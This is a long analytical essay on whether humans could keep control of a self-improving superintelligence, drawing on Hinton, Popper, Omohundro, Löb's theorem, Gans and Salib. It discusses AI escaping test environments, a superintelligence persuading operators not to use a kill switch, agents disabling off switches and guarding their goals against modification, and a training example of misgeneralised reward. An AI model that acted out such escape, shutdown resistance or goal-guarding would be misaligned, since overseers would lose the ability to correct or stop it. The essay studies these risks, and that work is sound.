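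Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. People can't so easily list the possible moves of an AI agent with access to a network. For example, the model's developers had not meant to allow the attack on Hugging Face.

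People can foresee even the best possible play in some settings. According to Arbital, they may already know the optimal strategy if a domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe at a superhuman level, for example. Engineers could try to confine a superintelligence to a similarly narrow setting, such as by letting it answer only yes or no, but it would then lose most of its usefulness. Vinge thought confinement wouldn't work anyway. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and gradually wins freedom by giving them "helpful advice".

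Some limits apply to any mind. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites writers who argue that the complexity of the environment limits how far ahead anyone can predict, and therefore what intelligence can achieve. For example, people can be fairly confident that no superintelligence will forecast the weather on a particular afternoon ten years from now. That doesn't help much with control, because getting out of a computer probably doesn't require doing anything so difficult.

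The most important difference is that a chess player knows what the opponent wants. If the player rated 2800 had secretly agreed to lose, the same skill would make a loss almost certain. Also, one side can win at chess only if the other doesn't. The robot in the off-switch game wants what is best for the human, so their goals don't conflict. A forecast about a superintelligence therefore depends heavily on its goals, which we can't learn from the size of the gap in intelligence.

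Hinton is also fairly confident that a superintelligence would win a contest with humans, but much less sure whether there would be one. If a superintelligence ever wanted to take control, he considers it "unlikely that we could stop it", Noema reports, so he thinks the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. In August 2026 he told CNN that he doesn't believe people will keep control of such systems by "just outthinking them", according to Egan.

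One might object that people can infer a lot without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. People could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Instrumental convergence is a similar inference, but it doesn't hold for every goal. Surprising behaviour also doesn't show how capable an agent is. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI could surprise people by searching among options that humans handle badly, and still be less competent than they are overall. Its operators would then be wrong to assume that its strange moves were good ones.

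### One premise, two conclusions

Hunt and Yampolskiy use the claim that nobody can predict a smarter mind as a reason to think control is impossible. Others conclude from the same claim that nobody can say whether control is possible. Neither conclusion follows without a further premise.

| Conclusion from "nobody can predict a smarter mind" | Further premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Control is impossible | Control requires people to predict the system's particular actions, and a merely probable prediction isn't enough |
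| Nobody can say whether control will last | The answer depends on those particular actions, and people can't learn it in any other way, such as from the system's goals or design |

The two conclusions are incompatible. If control required such predictions and people couldn't make them, people would know that control was impossible. An agnostic therefore has to reject Hunt and Yampolskiy's premise that control requires such predictions, which their argument needs. Vinge drew both conclusions in 1993, when he called the future unknowable and also "beyond any hope of control".

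The agnostic is right to reject the claim that an unpredictable program can't be controlled, since Wiener's programmer could still switch off a program whose moves he couldn't foresee. Anyone who uses a working chess program also knows that its next move will be legal. A person can learn something about all of a program's possible actions from its design, without predicting any one of them.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to an AI that builds its own successor. The AI has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it must rely on general statements that hold for all the successor's actions. This puts it in much the same position as its human makers. If it could find good grounds for trusting its successor, people could try to check them, but the grounds might be far too complicated for a human to follow.

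The agnostic's further premise fails for chess, where the goal is known and the outcome is easy to predict. It is more plausible for a superintelligence, but mainly because nobody yet knows what such a system would pursue or how well its limits would hold, rather than because it is more intelligent than people. A person could be just as unsure what a stranger of average intelligence would do with a key to their house if they didn't know the stranger's intentions.

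### A class with no members

Hinton also relies on the lack of past cases. "We've never had to deal with things smarter than us," he said in the podcast, adding that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities".

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year because many similar houses have stood for many years and some have burned. Those houses are its reference class, the past cases it uses to estimate the probability of a new one. The reference class for self-improving superintelligences is empty and would fill slowly. Farnam Street, in a discussion of the philosopher Karl Popper, calls history a unique process that runs only once. A first superintelligence that stayed under control would be only one case, and the next system might be quite different.

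Forecasters can use a broader class instead, but then they have to choose one, such as technologies, animals or large pieces of software. People have permanently lost control of very few technologies. Less intelligent animals seldom control more intelligent ones, and the only good exception Hinton knows of is a baby controlling its mother. Nearly all large pieces of software have had security flaws. A self-improving superintelligence would resemble the members of each class in some ways, but the classes suggest very different risks. This difficulty is called the reference-class problem, and insurers face it too, because a house may be thatched, old and close to a fire station. Insurers can check their choice of class against the next year's fires, but nobody can check a choice of class for superintelligence before one exists.

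In Harvard Gazette, Zittrain gives two reasons why even experience with earlier AI systems may be a poor guide. The first, which he calls "vertical" uncertainty, is that later systems may look quite different from those that built them. The second, "horizontal" uncertainty, is that systems that communicate can change one another's behaviour in ways that testing a single model before release would not reveal. In the Hugging Face incident, systems that were supposed to be isolated did communicate with one another, and this appears to have changed how they operated.

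He also gives the sceptics' reply. If the danger consists of unknown unknowns, "how could one rebut a problem whose definition is that it can't be defined?" This objection is justified against anyone who says only that there may be unknown dangers. But an agnostic can make specific claims, such as that nobody knows what a system will pursue after many rounds of self-improvement, or how a large group of systems will behave together. Researchers can investigate these questions, and their results could in principle show that the agnostic is wrong.

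A good forecast is also sometimes possible when the reference class is empty. In the nineteenth century, the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier each used Uranus's departures from its expected orbit to calculate where an unknown planet must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how Galle, at the Berlin observatory, then found Neptune where they had said it would be. They could predict this without a record of earlier planets found by calculation because they had Newton's mechanics, which had already passed many tests on other bodies.

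A well-tested theory can therefore replace a record of cases. There is no such record for superintelligence, and no theory of how a trained system's goals change as it becomes more capable is nearly as reliable as Newton's mechanics. So the lack of precedent is a strong argument that nobody knows today whether humans would keep control. It is a weaker argument that nobody *can* know in advance, because someone might develop a theory that reliable before anyone builds a superintelligence.

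### Why ignorance doesn't mean fifty-fifty

Someone who accepts that nobody knows might put the probability that humans keep control at one half. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. On this reasoning, humans will either keep control or lose it, so each outcome gets a half.

Giving every possibility equal probability makes the answer depend on how one divides them up. If someone splits "humans lose control" into "humans lose it suddenly" and "humans lose it gradually", the chance of keeping control drops from one half to a third, although nothing about the machines has changed. The rule also gives absurd results when one applies it to different periods. Suppose a person gives a probability of one half to losing control within ten years of the first superintelligence, and also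 one half to losing it within a hundred. The probability of losing it between year 10 and year 100 is then zero, which is too confident a claim for someone who knows nothing about the outcome.

Even where one half is a reasonable starting probability, it can mean two different things. For a coin known to be fair, one half rests on a lot of knowledge, and ten heads in a row shouldn't change it. For a coin of unknown bias, the mathematician Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This is also one half before the first toss, but after ten heads in a row it is 11/12. Anyone who chooses one half out of ignorance should therefore be ready to change it quickly as evidence comes in.

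A range describes ignorance better. Hinton said that the probability of AI taking over is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", according to Fortune. This doesn't mean that it is probably near the middle. He also often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, which is a narrower outcome than loss of control, and he calls that figure "just gut". He based it on the thought that people are still the ones making these systems, and are ingenious. There's nothing inconsistent in having a hunch and admitting that no method produced it, although a figure like this easily loses the admission when other people repeat it. (What people should do when they can't narrow the range is a question about decisions, which a better estimate of the range wouldn't settle by itself.)

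### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

Popper gave a general argument against predicting history. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that scientific laws allow people to foretell the course of history, as many Marxists thought they could foretell the end of capitalism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

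1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper supported the middle step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who had a full description of a future invention would already have invented it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether "a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods.

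The argument seems to fit the control of AI unusually well. If researchers could describe in detail the method that will one day control a superintelligence, or the flaw through which one will escape, developers could use the method or fix the flaw now. Both the methods of control and the ways around them depend partly on things nobody knows yet, so nobody can work out today which will stay ahead. Popper's remark about calculating machines would apply to the AI as well. A system that sincerely promised to remain safe couldn't know what it would later discover, or how that would affect its promise.

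He also distinguished trends from laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a trend can't support a prediction by itself, because it may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. This counts against Agar's expectation that progress in AI will bring a solution to the control problem, and equally against predicting a loss of control just by extrapolating the recent growth in AI capabilities.

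Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* raises several objections. People can sometimes foresee the outline of an invention without knowing the details, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. More seriously, Popper's middle step may be true only by definition. A professor could tell a class that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. This is true of any such questions, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any. Similarly, nobody can now know a method of control that people have yet to discover, but it doesn't follow that control needs one. The methods people already have might be enough, or might need only more work.

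That possibility refutes the logical version of the argument but not the practical one. The Mises Wire writer would bet that future discoveries will influence history. It is also a safe bet that they will influence whether humans can control a superintelligence, since developers don't claim to have a method that would work for one.

People can also know some things about future knowledge. Turing's proof shows that nobody, however clever, will ever write a program that can correctly determine whether any given program will halt. Cryptography has a more useful example, the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. If the key stays secret and nobody reuses it, the coded message reveals nothing about the original except its length, however intelligent the attacker is. Mathematics can therefore rule out a successful direct attack on the code in advance, but a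 superintelligence could still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

Popper applied his conclusion to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and he allowed conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". He thought long-term unconditional predictions were possible only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, where astronomers can forecast eclipses. A self-improving AI connected to the rest of the world would be none of these. But much of what people need to know is conditional, such as whether a system of a given design would disable its off switch if it had the chance.

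Popper thought the future unknowable, so he recommended changing society one piece at a time, so that people could notice and correct unintended harm. For AI, this would mean gradual correction of the kind Agar expects. Nobody would need to foresee the end result, but every mistake would have to leave people able to correct it.

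## Have we really no experience of superior intelligence?

Hinton's agnosticism depends on the claim that people have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves, which is only partly true. Patients rely on surgeons who know far more about medicine than they do, and anyone can own a program that plays chess better than the world champion. Gorillas live alongside a more intelligent species, and infants live with their parents. The less able party keeps control in some of these cases and has none in others, and the reasons for the difference may also apply to a superintelligence.

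### Gorillas

The most discouraging case is what Russell calls the gorilla problem, in an account quoted by *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. Humans are physically weaker than gorillas (Taipei Times, 2024), so strength doesn't explain their dominance. If intelligence does, people who build something more intelligent than themselves could end up in the gorillas' position. The AI wouldn't need to be hostile, since people harm gorillas mostly to get farmland, minerals or meat.

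In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of humanity's power therefore comes from the culture and technology that people have built up together. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a system trained on human writing starts with a large part of that culture.

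Carlsmith mainly objects that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build an AI and how much power they give it. He adds that this control may not be enough to get the results people want. The gorilla problem therefore shows how badly things can go for a less intelligent party that has no say in what the more intelligent one becomes, but people do have a say in what AI becomes, at least at the start.

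### Ants that give the orders

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines a less intelligent species that does have a say. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what instructions would work out well for the ants. He describes several versions, including these:

- Humans do only the tasks that ants understand. They build bridges and spear anteaters but never learn about infectious disease, so they can't help when the colonies start dying.
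- Humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the colonies in order to kill them.
- Humans may study disease but take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.
- Humans do what the ants would want if they understood more. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

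The ants lose most of the benefit if they restrict the humans to actions that ants understand, but if they let the humans go further, the humans make the important decisions. This problem arises even when the more intelligent party is perfectly obedient, because directing someone requires a sensible preference among the things they could do.

Nobody has observed such ants, so the thought experiment doesn't count as experience. How far it applies to AI depends on the size of the gap in intelligence. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers may have a smaller gap in mind, one where people could still make useful decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and mentions quantum physics as a subject that may already be near the limit of human understanding. People also have an advantage over the ants, because they can ask the system for an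 explanation, reject it and ask for another.

### Mothers and infants

Hinton's one exception to his claim, a baby controlling its mother, is also his model for AI. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In an interview, he said a baby can control its mother because she can't bear the sound of its crying, hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Hinton thinks an AI with such instincts could rewrite its own code to remove them but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers wouldn't want to stop caring.

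A baby has very little control over its mother. It can get her to feed it at three in the morning, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated or moving to another country. The relationship is much closer to Yampolskiy's delegated control, in which the machine decides what is good for people. Hinton largely accepts this. He told Zhao that people would have to stop thinking of themselves as the boss, and TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that an assistant is someone you can fire but "you can't fire your mother". His example supports the hope that a superintelligence could treat people well, but not that people could overrule it.

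The care is not completely reliable either. Some mothers neglect their children, and other adults then have to step in. Hinton said only that *most* AI mothers would want to keep their instincts, and he expects other AI mothers to restrain any that go wrong.

*The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reports that Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, rejects the proposal because she thinks people should never give up their dignity, and that she wants AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care is feminine. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that AI researchers are creating beings, and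 says they are creating "interactive fiction". Li's objection is the most relevant to control, because the proposal gives up a lot of human agency. Marcus's matters less here, because a program, such as a computer worm, can be hard to stop without being conscious.

When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since tried it in a small simulated world, where people ask a program for water while it earns rewards from a separate task. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network which actions harm people, and is then removed. Balogh proves that if a learner's goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, it will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. So a system doesn't start to care about people just by getting better at its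 task. Developers would have to give an AI this concern, as evolution gave it to mothers.

Suppose a program multiplies the reward for each action by a care score. A harmful action with a reward of 100 and a care score of 0.2 counts as 20, so it beats a helpful action with a reward of 3 and a full score of 1. Balogh instead uses a veto, which rules out the harmful action however large its reward. His protected networks did no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the water world has only 27 kinds of situation, and the veto works only as long as nothing tampers with it. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto.

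### Experts and the people who employ them

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of employing someone who knows more than you do. The principal hires an agent but can't fully check the agent's work, and the agent's interests may differ from the principal's. Alfonseca and colleagues describe controlling a superintelligence in these terms, with humans as the principal.

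Suppose a mechanic can make an extra £200 by recommending a repair that a car doesn't need. If the customer finds out, the mechanic keeps the £200 but loses £1,000 in future business. Cheating then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. In general, it pays if

*G* > *qL*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *q* is the chance of discovery and *L* is the loss that follows. The customer doesn't need to understand engines. A second mechanic can inspect the car, and the first needs customers. Patients have similar protection from second opinions, licensing and the courts, and they can usually refuse an operation.

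People therefore have a lot of experience of controlling experts, and it mostly goes well. But expertise in surgery doesn't make a surgeon more generally intelligent than a patient, and the patient may know more about another subject, such as tax. A superintelligence would also change the numbers in the formula. The chance of discovery would fall as its work became harder to check. If that chance were 5%, the penalty would have to be £4,000 to deter the same £200 fraud. The possible gain would rise as the AI found more ways to use its position, and the penalty would shrink if people couldn't manage without the AI. A penalty also works only on an agent that cares about it.

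### States and companies

A company can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have been groups, such as countries and corporations, and that corporations are much more capable than individuals at some tasks, especially those that many people can work on at once. So people have lived for thousands of years with groups that can do far more than any one person.

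Humans have a mixed record of controlling these entities. Voters regularly dismiss governments, but some dictatorships have lasted for decades. States don't escape control more often partly because they consist of people, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

Carlsmith points out that human abilities limit corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that wouldn't apply to a fully non-human corporation. A government whose soldiers, clerks and tax collectors were all AI systems would not have to worry that its staff might share the public's objections. Experience with states is therefore much less relevant to a superintelligence that doesn't need people than to organisations that still do.

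### Machines that are already superhuman

People already have complete control over some machines that far outperform them at particular tasks. The best chess programs are much stronger than Deep Blue was in 1997 and just as easy to shut down. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell considers a similar argument, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and thinks it hardly deserves a reply.

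Calculators and chess programs show that a machine can greatly exceed people at a task without becoming harder to control. But they are a weak general argument for safety, because whether a machine becomes harder to control depends on the task, and arithmetic doesn't help it resist anyone. Russell similarly notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this hasn't given them any power over us.

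Russell also argues that people could no more "just switch off" a superintelligence than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo was unbeatable only at Go, and people could easily switch it off. The comparison holds only if a superintelligence can interfere with its own off switch and, as in Bostrom's argument about survival, has a reason to.

Hacking does bear on control. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at a conference in August 2026, Hinton called recent cases of AI systems escaping from companies' isolated test environments "scary". Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, accepted that there were security risks but disputed the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world. Li said that AI is a tool. Both may be right, but a tool that gets out of its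 test environment is already harder to control than a chess program. Conitzer thinks that an AI vastly better than people at a few things, such as engineering, could be disastrous even if it understood the world less well overall.

### When the less able party keeps control

Four conditions help to explain who has control in these cases.

| More able party | Does it need the less able party? | Does it share that party's interests? | Do rivals of similar ability check it? | Can the less able party replace it? | Who has control? |
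|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (with gorillas) | No | Rarely | Rarely on the gorillas' behalf | No | Humans |
| Mother (with infant) | No | Strongly | Yes, other adults | No | Mostly the mother |
| Surgeon (with patient) | Yes, for income | Partly | Yes, other surgeons | Usually | Mostly the patient |
| State (with citizens) | Yes, for taxes and labour | Partly | Sometimes | In democracies | Varies |
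| Chess program (with player) | Yes, for a computer and power | It has none of its own | No | Yes | The player |

In these cases the less able party has control only where the other needs it and where it can replace the other. Both conditions would hold at first with a self-improving AI. It would need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. That need would shrink as machines took over the work, and the AI could speed this up by designing better machines. Meanwhile, people would come to need the AI, which would make it harder to replace. Hinton doesn't trust kill switches because he thinks a superintelligence could persuade the person in charge that without it the electricity would fail and the world would starve. It would be even more persuasive if people really did depend on it for electricity and food.

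Replacing the system would also become harder. Developers can easily go back to the previous version if the current one is only slightly better. After many rounds of improvement, the last version they fully trusted might be so much weaker that, if they went back to it, they would lose to every competitor who didn't go back to an older version.

Rival AI systems could help protect people if they improved at about the same speed. But if two systems start out equal and one doubles its capability every four months while the other takes six, after two years the first will have improved 64-fold and the second 16-fold, making the first four times as capable. Even evenly matched rivals would not necessarily protect people. Rivalry among humans has never given gorillas control over them. A second surgeon protects a patient because the patient can choose between the two, but gorillas have no such choice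 among humans.

Of the four conditions, only shared interests need not weaken as a system becomes more capable. A mother doesn't care less about her child as she learns more. But shared interests have to survive every redesign of the system, and the table suggests that on their own they lead to good treatment but not control.

Conitzer's ant example suggests that the less able party must also be able to tell when something has gone wrong. A patient doesn't need to understand surgery to know that a knee still hurts. People might be able to judge a superintelligence by its results in the same way, but only if they can see those results while they can still act. This would probably get harder as the system took on work that people understood less well.

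### A party that redesigns itself

None of the more able parties in these cases repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. A surgeon is about as able this year as last year, and a mother can't edit her own hormones. A state comes closest, because it can rewrite its own rules, though even a state can't redesign the people it consists of. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament and so removed one of the main checks on its later actions.

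So Hinton's claim is too strong if it means that people have no relevant experience. They have often controlled others who were more able than they were in some respect, so ability alone doesn't decide who is in control. But he is right that nobody has dealt with something that is more intelligent in nearly every respect and becomes still more so by changing itself. Because of the reference-class problem, the cases can't give us a probability that people could control such a system, but they do give a reason for caution. People have kept control mainly by being needed and by being able to find a replacement, and a self-improving system would probably need them less and be harder to replace.

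## Do a system's goals survive self-improvement?

Shared interests can protect people from a superintelligence only if they last through every redesign. To keep control as well, people need the system to stay willing to accept correction. If a system with good goals reliably passes them on to its successors, people have to get the goals right only at the start. If a system passes on bad goals just as reliably, each generation is better than the last at resisting correction, so people need to correct it early. If the goals drift, people have to check and restore them in every generation.

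The four views therefore depend on different assumptions. Those who want to design control into the system need good goals to persist. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a system will end up with goals nobody intended and then keep them. Those who expect engineers to fix faults as they appear can accept some drift in goals, provided the engineers notice it and can still step in. Those who think nobody can know in advance whether control will last point out that no system has yet gone through many rounds of self-improvement.

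Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a plan, popular at AI companies, to have AI systems do the alignment research during self-improvement. He argues that if people take no further part, the combined system they start with is either aligned or not, and building it is their last alignment work. He thinks such a process is better than nothing but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

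### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that a self-improving agent would guard its goals, because it would judge any change by its current goals. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the original agent would consider the result a disaster. The original agent would therefore try to prevent the change if it saw it coming, and would not make such a change itself.

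This argument shows that an agent has a reason to protect its goals, but not that the goals will survive. Suppose a chess robot expects to win 1,000 games with its present design. A new design would win 3,000, but has a 10% chance of losing interest in chess and winning none. The new design wins 2,700 games on average, so the robot should switch by its own standards. If each successor faces a similar choice, it should switch for the same reason, and after ten rounds the chance that the goal has survived is only about 35%.

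Omohundro also allowed exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, because rivals who knew about the desire would be less likely to attack.

The argument also assumes that the agent knows what its goals are and can foresee how a change will affect them. An engineer can copy a chess program's explicit goal exactly into the next version, but a trained network has no line of code that states its goals. It could therefore have good reason to preserve its goals without knowing how.

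### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent with an explicit goal and flawless logic has trouble trusting its successor. Researchers call an agent "tiling" if it builds similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how the first agent can trust later ones to keep goals like its own.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered agents that act only on proof. In simplified form, the difficulty arises as follows:

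1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference.
2. The agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It can't foresee the successor's particular actions, so it can't prove in advance that each one is safe. It knows only that the successor will have found a proof in T for each.
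4. To approve the successor, the agent must therefore prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe.
5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", T can already prove S.

An example shows why the fifth step is fatal. Let S be the statement that pressing a certain red button is safe. Suppose T could prove, without any information about what the button does, that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove S, even if the button sets off a bomb. An agent that could prove the same conditional for every action could prove every action safe, so its proofs would be worthless.

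The successor may be perfectly safe. The trouble is that its predecessor can't establish this by the only kind of reasoning it accepts.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker formal system. T can often prove that a weaker system makes no mistakes, so the agent can approve a successor that uses one. That successor can then approve a third agent only if the third uses a still weaker system. Each generation has to trust less mathematics than the one before, even though it is supposed to be an improvement, and eventually no weaker system is left to pass on.

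Another way around the obstacle is to keep a fixed checker outside the agents. An agent that reads a successor's proof in T has no reason to doubt it, because the agent could have used the same proof itself. The obstacle appears only when the agent must approve all the successor's proofs before seeing them. Engineers could require every generation to submit each proof to the same checker before acting. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple checker could check the proofs of a very intelligent agent. But no generation could improve the checker or move to a better formal system. The proofs would also be about a description of the world, so an action can be proved safe and still cause harm if the description is wrong or incomplete.

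The obstacle is easy to overstate. Mathematicians can't prove from the axioms of arithmetic that arithmetic is free of contradictions, but they trust it anyway. An AI could likewise trust its successor without proof, and no company is building a general-purpose agent that acts only on proof. For most real systems, it is more useful to ask whether an agent can have good reasons, short of proof, to trust its successor.

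### From proof to probability

The decision theorist Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and says that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A property tiles if each version trusts the next to keep it.

Some ways of making decisions fail this test even when the goal stays the same. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on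 average, compared with nothing for one that would refuse. An ordinary agent that knew the game was coming would therefore rewrite itself to pay on heads.

The agent still has the goal of making money after the change, but it now does the opposite on heads. Anyone who relied on tests of the old version would predict the new one's behaviour wrongly. So even when people know that a system has kept its goal, they can't assume it will behave as it did before.

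An agent that follows updateless decision theory doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays the $10 without having to change. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. In the simplest version, though, the agent chooses its plan for every situation in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

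Demski and colleagues also prove a result for a more realistic agent that decides case by case. This agent doesn't know what its later choices will be, only that it will make them by the same rule. The proof needs stronger assumptions. For example, each self-modification can set the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must estimate the value of a future choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare this estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe".

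Part of the difficulty is that a real agent has not worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. Bayesian theories of rational belief commonly require that no bookmaker could get an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. A bookmaker with a faster computer can always do this to a real agent. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires only that an agent's beliefs not be *easy* to exploit in this way. It lets an agent give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted, including some about its own reasoning, which is where the proof-based agents got stuck.

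Logical induction has not solved the tiling problem, however. An agent that uses it can start with almost any beliefs, so a plan it would have committed to at the start may be foolish. Demski worked on a version of updateless decision theory based on logical induction, but he and his co-authors say that the result was not very good and yielded no tiling theorem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace such problems to the fact that a real agent is part of the environment it has to model. Its model has to fit inside that environment, and it has to reason about itself as well. Traditional theories instead treat an agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail.

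This research shows how much an agent would need to know about its own reasoning before it could guarantee that its goals would last, but it doesn't show that goals can't last. Demski and colleagues accept that their theorems are a long way from giving practical advice. A tiling theorem would also work the same way for harmful goals as for helpful ones, so it could guarantee that a harmful agent stayed harmful.

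### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

An AI that can't guarantee its successor's goals faces the same problem as the people who built it. It might therefore decide not to build a successor, which would stop recursive self-improvement without human effort.

The economist Gans (2017) models this idea in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it operates in an economy where the strong can take everything from the weak. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would use all its resources to become more powerful, and would take the paperclip AI's resources as well. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist switched off and makes some with metal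 it gets by trade. It still uses AIs that specialise in research, because it can withhold resources from them.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of handing over what it seized. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be quite sure it had enough power and would keep accumulating more. He admits that he can't answer another objection. If an AI could improve itself directly and commit the improved version to its old goals, it would have nothing to fear, and the danger to people would return. His model assumes that the AI can't do this, whereas Omohundro expected that it would.

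The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls Gans's paper excellent but considers its assumptions debatable, and argues for a similar conclusion without them. He considers several ways in which a paperclip AI might pass on its goals:

- It could copy its stated goal into a new system. If the goal counts only the paperclips that the system itself makes, the copy is a rival for metal.
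- It could train the new system to pursue the very same goal. But training can instil a different one. If the first AI has come to value bending metal, and the second discovers that casting paperclips is quicker and comes to value casting, each is an obstacle to the other.
- It could make millions of exact copies. Copies with self-centred goals would compete, and large groups often do things that none of their members intended.

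Researchers have seen training go wrong in the way the second case requires. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key it collected could earn a reward. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

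Salib thinks an AI will first recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, then become able to build a successor, and only later become able to align one. He bases this order on difficulty, since most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is risky, only a few can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

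One objection is that an AI may solve alignment first, by learning to give a successor its *own* goals. It would then improve itself without hesitation, and any bad goals it had would persist. Salib replies that if alignment were that easy, people would probably have solved it too. This is reassuring only if aligning a successor is as hard for the AI as aligning the AI is for people. The AI has an advantage because it could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself. People can't do this with their own minds, although they could use the same experiments to study the AI.

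Salib's argument also holds only if the AI is cautious. The chess robot above accepted a 10% risk to its goal because the new design would win three times as many games, and it would have accepted any risk below two-thirds. By the same reasoning, an AI should build a successor that has a 1% chance of making a thousand times as many paperclips and a 99% chance of making none. Salib shows that an AI could lose something by building a successor, but whether it refrained would depend on how much it could gain.

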